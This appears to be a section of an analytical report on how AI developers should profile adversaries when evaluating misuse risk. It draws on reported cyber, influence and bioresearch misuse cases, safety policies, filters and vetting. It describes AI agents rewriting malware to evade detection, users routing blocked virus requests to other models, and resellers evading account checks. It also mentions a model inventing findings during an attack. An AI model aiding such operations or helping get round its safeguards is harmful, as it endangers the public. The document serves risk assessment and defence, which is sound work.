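For fraud and ransomware, estimating the total risk from all actors seems worthwhile even with rough inputs, because evaluators can use each year's losses to correct the estimate. For a deliberate epidemic, a worst-case profile is the better basis for deciding whether a model needs strong safeguards, provided that evaluators also test less skilled people. Estimating the total is still worthwhile there, mainly to find out which assumptions matter most. In Righetti's model, one of them is how many science graduates would want to start an epidemic if they could.

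## What reported misuse shows about skill and resources

Most existing estimates of who would misuse a model, and how well they would do, come from expert judgement. AI companies have more direct evidence because they can read what banned users asked for. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic, their employer, banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They found that technical sophistication was only weakly related to how worrying a person's misuse was. If that were true of attackers in general, an evaluator would learn very little from an adversary profile that relied on technical skill.

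### A score for 832 banned accounts

Guru and colleagues summarised what each account had done and matched the summaries to ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of intruders' methods, which gave 13,873 observations. They then scored each account from 0 to 100 by adding points for the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm requested, and the observed or potential impact. The total determines whether an account is rated low, medium, high or critical risk.

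Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply their components, so if any one is zero, the total risk is zero. Guru and colleagues wanted a score that stays meaningful when a component is missing or unclear. In one of their examples, an inexperienced user experimenting with a coding tool accidentally produces an attack program that can spread by itself. Multiplication would give a risk of zero because the user has no malicious intent, but a developer would want to know about the case. In another example, someone deliberately builds working malware but has no known victim yet.

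Addition has a cost, which two invented users can illustrate. Suppose each part runs from 0 to 1 and all three count equally.

| | Actor | Model's contribution | Impact | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental inventor | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Ordinary criminal | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.22 |

The sums are equal, although the criminal is much more likely to hurt someone. That is acceptable if investigators use the score to decide which accounts to examine first. Using it to estimate total harm would be a mistake, because someone who never attacks adds nothing to that total. Guru and colleagues state that their scores measure how concerning a case is and do not predict whether an attack will succeed.

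In the first six months of the study, 33.5% of accounts scored medium risk or higher, and in the second six months 56.1% did. Most of the change was a shift from low to medium risk. Anthropic had given Verizon 11 months of the data for Verizon's annual report on data breaches. *2026 DBIR AI as catalyst*, a blog post about that report, says that under 1% of the 793 accounts in the 11-month data, or seven at most, were at high or critical risk.

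Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. For detection to explain all of it, a riskier account's chance of entering the sample, relative to a low-risk one's, would have had to grow by a factor of about 2.5 between the two halves. That is a large change, but Anthropic expanded its cyber detection after discovering a major espionage campaign in September 2025, around the start of the second half. The requests also changed, with fewer about building tools and more about working inside a victim's network. This suggests that people's behavior really shifted, though new detection methods could also have made such requests easier to find.

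Over the whole year, most accounts were used to get help preparing an attack. About 69% were used to develop tools, mostly malicious software, while only 6.5% were used to move between computers inside a network the user had already entered. Verizon found that under 2.5% of the AI-assisted actions involved uncommon techniques, according to TechTarget. The median technique was already available in 55 known malicious programs. The model probably saved little more than time for someone who could find and adapt one of those programs, but the same help could be much more useful to someone who could not.

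### What a correlation of 0.28 means

The score includes a rating of technical sophistication, so Guru and colleagues removed that rating before comparing sophistication with the rest of the score. The correlation was 0.28, so differences in sophistication accounted for about 8% (0.28 squared) of the variation in the rest of the score. If both measures followed a bell curve, the more sophisticated of two randomly chosen accounts would have the higher remaining score about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The number of techniques an account used was no better a predictor, with a correlation of 0.27.

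With 832 accounts, the 95% confidence interval for the first correlation runs from about 0.22 to 0.34, so chance is not a serious problem. Selection is a bigger concern. Guru and colleagues chose accounts that Anthropic had already caught and whose activity they could describe in enough detail to match to ATT&CK. The sample therefore probably lacks many dabblers, who left too little to describe, and many experts, who avoided notice.

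Leaving out both ends of a scale weakens a correlation. Suppose sophistication and risk had a correlation of 0.5 among all attackers, but sophistication varied only half as much in the sample as it did in that population. The standard correction for restricted range predicts a correlation in the sample of

(0.5 × 0.5) ÷ √(1 − 0.5² + 0.5² × 0.5²) ≈ 0.28

Sophistication would then explain 25% of the variation among all attackers but only 8% in the study. Nobody knows how much the real sample was restricted, so the true correlation could be close to 0.28 or well above it. Errors in rating people's skill from their use of a chatbot would also lower the correlation.

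Guru and colleagues conclude that skill is a weak predictor of how much uplift a model gives, but their score doesn't measure uplift, even after they remove sophistication from it. The remaining score includes the impact of the operation and a judgement of how much the model contributed. No account has a matching record of what the same person achieved without the model, so an expert who would have succeeded anyway and a beginner who depended on the model for everything could receive similar scores.

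An account's requests were a better guide to its score. The 54 accounts that used the model to move around inside a victim's network averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Taken at face value, this favours content-based tests, but part of the gap comes from the scoring itself, because Guru and colleagues gave this kind of activity some of the heaviest weights.

Guru and colleagues expect requests to become a less reliable way to tell actors apart as more people ask for help with activity inside networks. They expect the difference to lie instead in the scaffolding that an actor builds around a model. Their main evidence is the espionage campaign of September 2025, which received the maximum score of 100. It used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than several low-risk accounts. It differed from those accounts in how its operators had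 linked the steps together.

Scaffolding is an attribute of the actor, and in Zhang's taxonomy it falls under skill with AI, which is separate from knowledge of the harmful field. The study therefore gives good reason to avoid a single label of "sophistication", but much weaker reason to stop describing the actor. An evaluator could test people who are good at hacking and people who are good at directing AI as separate adversaries.

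The case for using scaffolding to distinguish attackers depends heavily on one campaign. Anyone can now download attack frameworks that do much of what that campaign's operators built for themselves, so the ability to build scaffolding may soon distinguish attackers as poorly as the ability to write malicious software does now.

### Four operations and what AI added

Accounts of individual cases give more detail about the people involved than the scores do. Anthropic gives each group it tracks a label beginning with GTG, for "generative threat group". The table compares GTG-1002's campaign, which scored 100, with three later operations. The account of GTG-1002 comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), and the other three come from its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

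| Operation | Skill and resources | What AI did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Chinese state-sponsored group, well resourced and professionally coordinated | 80–90% of the tactical work | About 30 targets and a handful of confirmed break-ins |
| GTG-20006 | Suspected Russian state espionage group with its own set of tools | Helped at every stage and rebuilt tools that security products had detected | More than 20 targets; took email from at least eight organisations and over 300,000 identity records |
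| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking team including two undergraduates | Searched for software flaws and possible targets around the clock | About 50 targets and at least three successful thefts or break-ins; more than a dozen possible new flaws in one month |
| GTG-50029 | One French-speaking hacktivist using stolen access to AI | Wrote tools and managed several AI agents | 42 targets, with access to at least 14; took an estimated 12–26 gigabytes of data |

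The hacktivist got into a third of the targets, and GTG-1002 got into about a sixth of its targets if "a handful" means five. This doesn't show that one activist outperformed a state, because GTG-1002 went after major technology companies and government agencies, while the hacktivist attacked political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers. The hacktivist also worked some months later, when better models were available.

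The gains seem to have been of different kinds. A state group already has skilled people, so AI mainly lets them do more. If people would otherwise have done all of GTG-1002's tactical work, handing 80–90% of it to the model would let the same staff run five to ten times as many operations. The real gain was probably smaller, because the operators had to check the model's results. It exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, including passwords that did not work. In 2025 Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

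AI reduced the work GTG-20006 had to do to replace tools that defenders had learned to recognise. The defence that Hutchins and colleagues proposed relies heavily on making attackers do that work. The group's AI agents checked whether security products had detected its software and kept changing it until the products no longer did. A beginner with no tools to protect would gain nothing from this help, and an uplift trial built around a single break-in would not measure it.

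Besides the break-ins, the hacktivist built a search service that exposed people linked to a political movement, using tens of millions of rows of data. A profile would place the hacktivist in the lowest tier for organisation, but with a language model's help, this one person did an amount of work that resembled a larger group's. Headcount may therefore be losing its value as a sign of what an actor can do, at least for work done entirely on computers.

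Money is also a less reliable limit. The hacktivist ran the campaign for a month on AI access stolen from paying customers. An evaluator who based the computing budget on what a poor activist could afford would have set it too low. Other criminals in the September report also switched to running their attacks through their victims' AI accounts once they had broken in.

Some of the actors' abilities did not improve with the rest. One criminal, a suspected affiliate of the data-theft collective ShinyHunters, ran an automated search of 1.8 million mobile apps for passwords and keys but left parts of the operation's own infrastructure exposed. In most of the operations, people still chose the targets, decided how to profit and reviewed the results. Anthropic warns against equating AI autonomy with harm, because a person directed every step in several of the most serious cases.

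A model also cannot easily provide access. Basu (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes a consultant in Mali who used Claude as the main engineer for a system to monitor 25 million phones. One person could now direct work that once needed a large engineering team, but the system would be useless without a connection to the country's phone networks. A profile that recorded only the consultant's skill and budget would omit this access, which made the help dangerous.

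### Whether sophistication still identifies an attacker

Anthropic's September report states that, for investigators, "sophistication has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation." That claim is about inferring the attacker from the attack. An evaluator instead starts with a known adversary and estimates what that adversary could do. The adversary's skill can still matter to that estimate, even if an attack's sophistication no longer helps identify the attacker.

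Suppose states run ten of every 100 operations, and nine of those ten look sophisticated. If 5% of the other 90 also look sophisticated, then about two in three sophisticated-looking operations come from states (9 out of 13.5). If AI raises that 5% to 40%, the share falls to one in five (9 out of 45), and investigators can no longer rely on apparent sophistication to identify a state operation. State operations would still be more than twice as likely as others to look sophisticated (90% against 40%).

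The cases support the investigators' version of the claim reasonably well. A lone activist, loosely connected criminals and a state group all ran campaigns against many victims with similar methods. Anthropic identified the Russian group from its targeting, language and working habits, as well as from public reporting.

These cases give much less support to the idea that skill no longer affects what people can do with a model. The undergraduates were studying at a school of computing and communications and belonged to a larger team. One had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was interviewing at another for a job in offensive operations. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes "two Chinese undergraduates who ran an automated exploit foundry", which makes the case sound more like the work of amateurs than Anthropic's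 account does.

The hacktivist's skill is harder to judge. This person used a custom scanner and exploited an undocumented flaw, which would once have indicated an expert. But Claude helped develop and debug the exploit, so the finished work does not show how much of the skill was the hacktivist's own. Anthropic claims that such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. That is a plausible baseline, but nobody observed the same person working without AI.

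Anthropic also chose the cases because they were notable and new, and says they are not typical misuse. A report selected this way will include few of the small groups that failed. It could describe the same three successes whether four amateurs had tried or 1,000. The retest of hacking challenges by Sperisen and colleagues is better evidence that novices can now do such work, because it does not have a comparable problem of missing failures, though its target was a practice network.

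Anthropic concludes that intent now distinguishes classes of actor better than sophistication does. The cases fit that view, since the hacktivist published political data while the ShinyHunters affiliates demanded money. This is another reason to record an adversary's goal next to Zhang's codes.

### Smaller gains in other reports

Other providers have often described AI as an improvement to existing operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) reported that threat actors were adding AI to their existing ways of working instead of building new ones around it. One example was an organised scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that tried to make its work more efficient and free of errors. In OpenAI's February 2026 report of the same title, the typical actor combined AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts.

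The limits of a language model's help are clearest in influence operations, which are covert campaigns to manipulate public opinion. A model mostly helps such a campaign with writing, and the campaign must find an audience by other means. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an elaborate operation built around a fake expert institute, with copied academic work and an index of countries' "sovereignty" that favoured Russia. The operation seems to have reached relatively small audiences.

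*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a Russian campaign in Latin America whose operators set up a fake research centre and recruited local staff, who apparently did not know whom they were working for. Much of what the centre published seems to have been original research by these employees. The operators used ChatGPT for other tasks, including making fake leaked documents. One of this actor's main resources was its ability to recruit and manage staff abroad, which the model did not replace.

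Anthropic's September report describes two operations that allow a rough comparison of writing with distribution. Anthropic rated the reach of both on the six-category Breakout Scale.

| | French advertising agency | Russian operation in the Central African Republic |
|---|---|---|
| Output | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages | Daily material for a radio station |
| Distribution | About 70 fake news sites and several hundred fake social media accounts | An FM station that the Wagner Group had created, Telegram channels and local news outlets |
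| Reach | Category Two: no sign of spread beyond its own network | Category Four |

The radio station seems to have mattered more than the number of articles. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic shut down the agency's account before its sites had built an audience, but it matches a wider pattern. Most of the influence content Anthropic found attracted little or no genuine engagement, and the widest reach came from state media. A test that scores only how persuasive a model's articles are would therefore overstate the risk from an actor with no way to reach readers.

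In hacking, descriptions of modest gains have quickly become outdated. In February 2026, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported productivity gains in researching targets, deception and writing malware. The May edition described a shift towards industrial-scale use. By November, Google had found what its analysts believe was the first attack that AI ran with no human involved at any stage (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). The obstacle that Anthropic had described a year earlier no longer stopped every attacker.

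Google named no group or state as responsible, though comments in the code were in Russian and stolen data suggested that the targets were French websites in media, entertainment and education. Its analysts expect others to use such systems because starting one takes little skill, but this is an inference from the software. Without knowing who built this system, nobody can tell whether it gave a beginner a new ability or saved an expert some work.

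More attempts do not always mean more capable attackers. After a vendor fixed two software flaws in October 2026, hundreds of programs that supposedly exploited them appeared within days. Most didn't work, and AI had probably written them. The people who produced them evidently either had not tested them or could not tell that they had failed. The same weakness limits the value of retries to an adversary with poor judgement.

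There are also signs that more attacks are succeeding. Google counted 22 flaws in August 2026 that attackers had exploited before the vendor knew about them, up from an average of eight a month in 2025. The count includes attacks with and without AI, so it doesn't show how much of the increase AI caused or which kinds of actor were responsible.

Microsoft (2026) reports in its *Digital Defense Report* that AI is making sophisticated capabilities easier to obtain and shortening attacks, but that tricking people remains a common way in. If an actor can already get in by deceiving an employee, help with finding rare software flaws may add little to the chance of success. Faster and more personal deception could add more, and even an actor with modest technical skill could use it.

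### What provider reports cannot see

A provider's records of misuse include only the people it catches, and skill may affect who gets caught. Suppose 1,000 beginners and 100 experts misuse a model, and the provider catches 60% of the beginners and 10% of the experts. Its records will contain 600 beginners and 10 experts, so experts will make up less than 2% of the recorded misusers even though they are about 9% of all misusers. The bias could also run the other way if experts' longer and more ambitious projects leave more traces, or if investigators spend most of their time on suspected state actors.

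Any calculation of total harm requires the number of actors, and counts of banned accounts are a poor estimate of it. A team can share one account, and one person can open several. Someone using stolen access appears to be the legitimate customer until the provider notices.

A provider also sees only its own part of an operation. Anthropic says it could see only GTG-1002's use of Claude, and OpenAI has found actors who used different companies' models for different jobs. A refused request can go to another model. In one case Basu describes, Claude blocked the most sensitive part of a virus project, and the users' platform sent it to a rival model with weaker safeguards. Anthropic's records alone would make the uplift from AI look smaller than it was.

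Misuse of open-weight models is even harder to observe, because no provider receives the requests. The automated attack that Google discovered used both leading commercial models and self-hosted ones. As locally run models improve, skilled actors who worry about detection have a good reason to switch to them. A company could then see fewer sophisticated users in its records even as their total number rose.

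Outcomes are often missing as well. Anthropic can watch an influence campaign being prepared, but once the campaign goes live, it has to rely on public reporting and other companies' data. Bans also obscure outcomes, because an operation that would have succeeded a week later may be recorded as a failure or as having only a potential impact.

Companies that investigate break-ins can see the damage whichever model the intruder used, although they may not be able to tell that AI was involved. Google's reports combine such investigations with records from its own model, Gemini. Companies can also confirm parts of each other's work. In July 2026, Microsoft independently described a method of theft that Anthropic later linked to GTG-20006. Such confirmation is valuable because AI companies decide which cases to publish, and they have commercial reasons to appear vigilant and to make their models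 seem powerful.

Even combined, these records provide no control group. In ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, says that every threat actor now probably uses AI in some capacity and has benefited from it. If so, investigators cannot compare today's attackers who use AI with similar attackers who do not. They could compare attackers with their own past operations, but defences, targets and the attackers' experience will also have changed.

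The number of undetected users is a more tractable problem. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking them, and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. A provider could do something similar with two independent ways of finding misuse, such as its own filters and tips from outsiders. (A tip from investigators of the Wagner Group led Anthropic to the operation in the Central African Republic.)

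Suppose the filters catch 200 people and outsiders identify 100, of whom the filters had already caught 40. The filters caught 40% of the people outsiders found. If they caught the same share of all misusers, the total would be 500 (200 ÷ 0.4), of whom the two methods together would have found 260 and missed 240. The estimate would probably be too low, because people careless enough to be caught by one method are easier for the other to catch too. A provider could make separate estimates for beginners and experts, if it could tell them apart, but these would still cover only people who use its models.

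## The adversaries assumed by safety policies and safeguards

A developer has to choose a model's safeguards before anyone has misused the model, so it has to decide whom the safeguards should stop. Many frontier safety policies do this by defining a dangerous ability in terms of who would gain it. For example, a policy might require stronger protection once a model could help a science graduate make a known weapon. Choosing a graduate rather than a school-leaver or a state laboratory affects which test results matter, how much the filters block and who may use the model.

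### Who the policies name

Zhang collected the descriptions of threat actors in twelve developers' policies as they stood on 21 April 2026. The survey covered hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The table paraphrases some of the descriptions.

| Developer | Weapons | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background; experts | Lone actors; professional hackers |
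| Microsoft | Medium-skilled people, for example with a scientific or technical education; experts with PhDs | Low-skilled people; well-resourced experts |
| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | Well-resourced states |
| Amazon | Anyone who is not an expert in the subject | Someone with undergraduate-level knowledge of hacking |
| G42 | Someone with only introductory experience of biology | A determined actor |
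| Magic | Experts and non-experts | A talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing |
| Cohere, NAVER, Nvidia | Nobody | Nobody |

The companies' labels for skill levels do not correspond to one another. A person with a science degree could be a "novice" in OpenAI's terms and "medium-skilled" in Microsoft's. Amazon's non-expert could be the same graduate or someone who has never studied science. Uplift figures from volunteers chosen to match each description would therefore not be comparable.

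Magic's hacker, an undergraduate with $1 million, is the only actor in the survey with a stated education, deadline and budget. The company's threshold concerns whether this student would have a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. The threshold has no baseline, but that matters little because an undergraduate's chance of doing so alone is close to zero. The budget is more important because it would buy 100,000 attempts at the average of about $10 per attempt in AISI's cyber tests, far more than most students could afford. Assuming such a large budget is cautious, since a model that gives a rich student little chance is unlikely to give a poorer one more.

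Several companies also promise realistic testing in their policies. Meta wants to model competent adversaries and account for their money, computing power and access to laboratories. Microsoft and OpenAI want their elicitation to match what real actors could achieve. Zhang objects that nobody can check these promises while terms such as "expert" and "well-resourced" remain undefined. The criticism is fair because a company could call almost any number of attempts realistic.

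Major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have mostly not published descriptions of threat actors. They also have the least opportunity to correct a wrong assumption after release.

### How the actor sets the level of security

The assumed actor also affects how well a company guards the model against theft. Google DeepMind reasons in its policy that the people who would gain most from help with weapons have low to medium resources, so they are unlikely to be able to steal the model as a group at RAND's OC3 level could. Anthropic argued similarly in May 2025, when it excluded sophisticated insiders from the security standard it was applying. It was mainly worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and it thought they were more likely to get one through a jailbreak than through theft.

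Both arguments depend on the thief keeping the model private. If a capable group stole the weights and published them, all the less capable people the policies address would have access to a copy without safeguards.

The list of possible misusers grows as models become more capable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, recommends that developers whose models can automate AI research protect those models against users backed by leading states. It also recommends controls on a developer's own staff, including its chief executive.

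### Anthropic's two adversaries

For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's policy describes two adversaries, each with its own threshold.

| | Known weapons | Novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Individuals or groups with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | A well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of leading programmes |
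| What the model would have to do | Significantly help them make or obtain a weapon and use it | Replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists, perhaps a few hundred people |
| Whom the safeguards should stop | Individual users and fairly small teams | Well-funded and well-staffed actors too |

The second column is recent. In April, the policy's example of the more capable adversary was a "moderately resourced" team with expert backing, and the threshold covered models that could significantly help such actors. Anthropic (2026) revised the threshold on 26 May, saying in its changelog that the new wording better tracks the threat that concerns it. A model now meets the threshold only if it can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise.

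When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 two weeks after the revision, it concluded that the model did not cross the novel-weapons threshold, even though it could significantly help well-resourced adversaries without its safeguards. The company called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models. Mythos 5 might well have crossed the threshold under the old wording. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company maintains in its later risk report that its models may significantly help relevant actors without meeting the new threshold.

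There is a reasonable case for the change. "Significantly help" is vague enough that it might cover a model that saves a skilled team a few weeks of reading. If the need for leading specialists is the main obstacle to a novel weapon, a model that can replace them is the most worrying kind. But a team can also get further by working faster, making fewer mistakes or running more experiments. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Mowshowitz accepts replacing specialists as a sensible main scenario but worries about considering only that route.

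### Which evidence counts for which actor

A developer's assessment of a model's risk can depend on which actor it considers. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5 would give limited help to people who otherwise lack the ability to develop chemical or biological weapons, but was uncertain how much it might speed up people who already have expertise.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) shows how the choice of actor determines which results matter. On two long virology tasks, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that the company considers notable. On practical questions with images, it scored 0.58, while experts averaged 0.221. Partly because of these results, Anthropic decided to treat the known-weapons threshold as crossed, though it says it cannot be fully confident either way.

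The same scores are weak evidence about the novel-weapons threshold, because a model can beat most virologists at answering questions without being able to replace a leading one. For that threshold, Anthropic relied more on difficult design problems and on the opinions of people who had worked with the model. Biology experts rated the model's help on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The median rating was 2, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields, and no expert gave a 4. Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross the threshold, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement, poor calibration and mistakes that take considerable expertise to catch.

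The last of these weaknesses affects the two adversaries differently. Testers found that users who knew how to challenge the model often caught its errors, while others carried them forward. Such errors should therefore hinder a beginner more than a team with several PhDs. They are still evidence against the model crossing the higher threshold, because that threshold concerns a team without the specialist who would notice them. For the lower threshold, Anthropic chose to be cautious rather than estimate precisely how often beginners would go wrong.

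One exercise was less reassuring. Five teams paired biologists with specialists in language models and had 16 hours to plan a defence against a fictional crop disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease and three had only general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of plan apart, and the best general team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic agrees that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise. The result suggests that the model can replace some specialists, but it is weak evidence that the model can replace a world-leading one, because there were only five teams and the plant specialists were not necessarily among the few hundred people the policy refers to.

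Three weeks later, Anthropic reached the same two judgements about its next model, Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of the weaknesses that had ruled out a crossing.

In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the novel-weapons threshold either. Graders estimated that reproducing the plans teams had made with Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days without it, compared with 8.4 days for plans made with Opus 5.5, but no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but wanted to know what higher result would have changed it, and doubted that the method would catch a sudden improvement in advance. Anthropic concedes in its policy that it cannot yet specify which evaluations will decide whether a model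 has crossed a threshold, so even a careful description of the adversary doesn't tell outsiders how much help to that adversary would be too much.

For now, these judgements do not fully determine whether safeguards are used. Companies have activated safeguards without establishing that a model has crossed a threshold. According to its *ChatGPT agent System Card*, OpenAI decided in July 2025 to treat ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology and chemistry, and activated the matching safeguards. Anthropic likewise applied its wider biological filters to the public versions of its autumn models, although it had judged that none of them crossed the higher threshold.

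### Filters designed for novices

Anthropic's earlier biological filters were narrower because they mainly targeted the less capable adversary. The September 2026 report that described the Russian espionage group and the French-speaking hacktivist also included five cases of biological research that worried Anthropic. The users were working scientists, and the company does not claim that any of them intended harm.

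| Case | What the user did | What the filters did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sought help with a grant application for risky virus research, through a platform that evaded Anthropic's regional restrictions | Blocked the requests; the platform's developer later sent such requests to other companies' models |
| 2 | Planned experiments on a dangerous virus over several weeks | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
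| 3 | Had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application in about an hour, through a reseller | Allowed it, because the stated aim was to weaken a virus |
| 4 | Used Claude for computational work on toxins with a stated medical purpose | Allowed nearly all of it |
| 5 | Used Claude to redesign toxins for a national research programme | Allowed nearly all of it |

In the first two cases the filters worked, at least on the models they protected. The researcher in the second case exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but Anthropic estimates that this help was mostly clerical, because only the less capable models responded.

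The filters also worked as designed in the last two cases. Anthropic had built them to keep novices from getting information about known weapons with potentially catastrophic effects. These users were professionals working on new compounds, so the filters were designed for neither the users nor the compounds. The filters would have scored well on a content test based on their own list of forbidden material, but a test based on the profile of an experienced researcher could have exposed the gap before release.

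Anthropic learned more from information about the users than from their requests. In the first case, its filter had already blocked the application, but the company investigated further, partly because a military institute was due to carry out work that the application described as civilian. In the last two cases, Anthropic had not established that the research was malicious, but it did not need to, because it banned the accounts for using Claude from countries it does not serve.

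### Intent that a request does not reveal

Professional research is hard to filter because the same knowledge can serve a vaccine programme or a weapons programme. If an honest scientist and a malicious one send a model the same words, a filter that sees only those words must allow both or block both. Training the filter on more data will not help, because nothing in the text shows which scientist is malicious.

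Checking for stated intent tends to catch the least careful users. In the fraud evaluation by Mai and colleagues, leaving out the criminal purpose multiplied the odds of a more usable reply by about 17. Anyone who knows this can leave their purpose out. Anthropic considers open malice a sign that an actor is probably not very sophisticated.

The user may not know the purpose of their own work. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, a Soviet programme that employed thousands of researchers to develop biological weapons. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research, so even a perfect lie detector would have cleared them.

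The same problem occurs outside biology. Anthropic's report describes a Chinese company that ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played over 4,700 invented people. At least 25,000 users talked to them in two weeks, believing the service was fully human. The instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing product, and no single conversation showed the deception or how the company made money from it.

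One response is to block more requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because sophisticated actors can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. When a filter blocked a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledges that the model's safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, and reports that they intervened in under 5% of sessions on average. That average understates the effect on biologists, whose sessions are far more likely to trigger the safeguards.

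In August, two months after the launch, Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85%. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the change was meant to reduce false alarms and that the filters still barred work with both harmful and beneficial uses, such as virology and toxicology. The history of these filters shows how much the choice of adversary can restrict other users. A filter aimed at novices can be fairly narrow, because novices need help with things that professionals consider basic and that few people have good reason to ask about, whereas one aimed at professionals has to cover much of what professionals do.

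A developer can use an adversary profile without identifying anyone, for example to decide how broad a filter should be or to estimate what would get past it. Profiles are of little use for trained refusals, because the model can't identify the user, and content tests suit refusals better. A filter based on text alone also treats everyone the same, so a developer who wants to treat people differently needs information from outside the conversation.

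### Checking the user instead of the request

After the five cases, Anthropic concluded that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. It had proposed a similar approach in October 2024, vetting partners on their trustworthiness and the benefits of their intended work. Its strongest model now comes in two versions. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable as the version for everyone, with strong safeguards in biology and cyber security. Mythos is the same model with fewer restrictions, and organisations can apply for it through separate verification programmes for each field.

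A developer can learn about its users in several ways. An identity check shows who opened the account, and an employer or university can confirm what the person works on. Account history can connect requests that look innocent on their own. One Russian buyer used Claude to obtain goods in ways that evaded European trade controls. Anthropic says each request, such as asking for a price or looking up a supplier, seemed mundane, and the pattern appeared only across the whole account.

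Account history is useful only if the company keeps it, and keeping it reduces users' privacy. Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that users of Fable 5 had to let Anthropic retain their data for 30 days. A drug company with unpublished results has good reason to dislike such a rule. But the platform in Anthropic's first case used a service that retained no data, which hid what its customers were asking.

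Vetting also shuts out honest people. Suppose 100,000 researchers apply for access, ten of whom would misuse it, and the vetting rejects 90% of the misusers and 5% of everyone else. It would keep out nine misusers and about 5,000 legitimate researchers. The harm to those researchers depends on what they can still do with the public model. Independent scientists and small laboratories would probably be wrongly rejected more often because they have fewer people to vouch for them, and scientists in unsupported countries may have no way to apply.

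The tenth misuser is a further problem because vetting by credentials favours applicants with training and an institution behind them, who are also the people best able to turn a model's advice into a result. All five of Anthropic's cases involved working scientists, and some had institutions or state programmes behind them. If the company had checked only that applicants were real researchers, it might have admitted them all. Vetting does give the company a name and a record of what that person did, which should discourage people who have a career to lose.

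Users can also evade the checks. Anthropic reports that resellers open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen cards, and use access keys stolen from legitimate customers. The account in the third case belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, so its history mixed the work of many people. After Anthropic banned the accounts in the first case, the platform's operator regained access within days and was using consumer subscriptions under new identities within weeks.

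These evasions take some effort, which may deter an impatient beginner. They are a much smaller obstacle to an organised group, or to anyone who can buy access from one. Tests of identity checks should therefore include an adversary who can buy a stolen account, as well as one who has to open a new account.

### Why open weights remove these options

None of this is possible with an open-weight model. There are no accounts to check or ban, and the developer can't give virologists one version and the public another. A developer could ask people to identify themselves before downloading the weights, but once one person shared a copy, everyone else could avoid the check.

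The release decision therefore has to account for every adversary, including those who will have better tools in a year. Zhang cites OpenAI's tests of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model, o3, on practical biology questions. If new evidence of misuse appeared, OpenAI could withdraw o3 or restrict it to trusted users, but it couldn't do either with gpt-oss-120b.

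Open weights have benefits that these comparisons leave out, such as access for researchers who would fail vetting. The adversary profile is still no less important, because if the only safeguard is the decision whether to release, developers who underestimate the adversary can't correct the mistake later with a better filter.

### What official guidance asks developers to say

Governments have begun to ask developers to describe the adversaries they assume, but mostly do not specify which ones to choose. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's threat profiles and its advice on matching red teams to the actor come from its voluntary draft guidelines, NIST AI 800-1.

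Developers can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to state which threat actors their security measures should stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. They also agree to match, in their evaluations, the elicitation abilities of the people likely to misuse the model. Anthropic's separate compliance document for the code and for California's frontier AI law uses the same actor with a basic technical background as the company's own policy.

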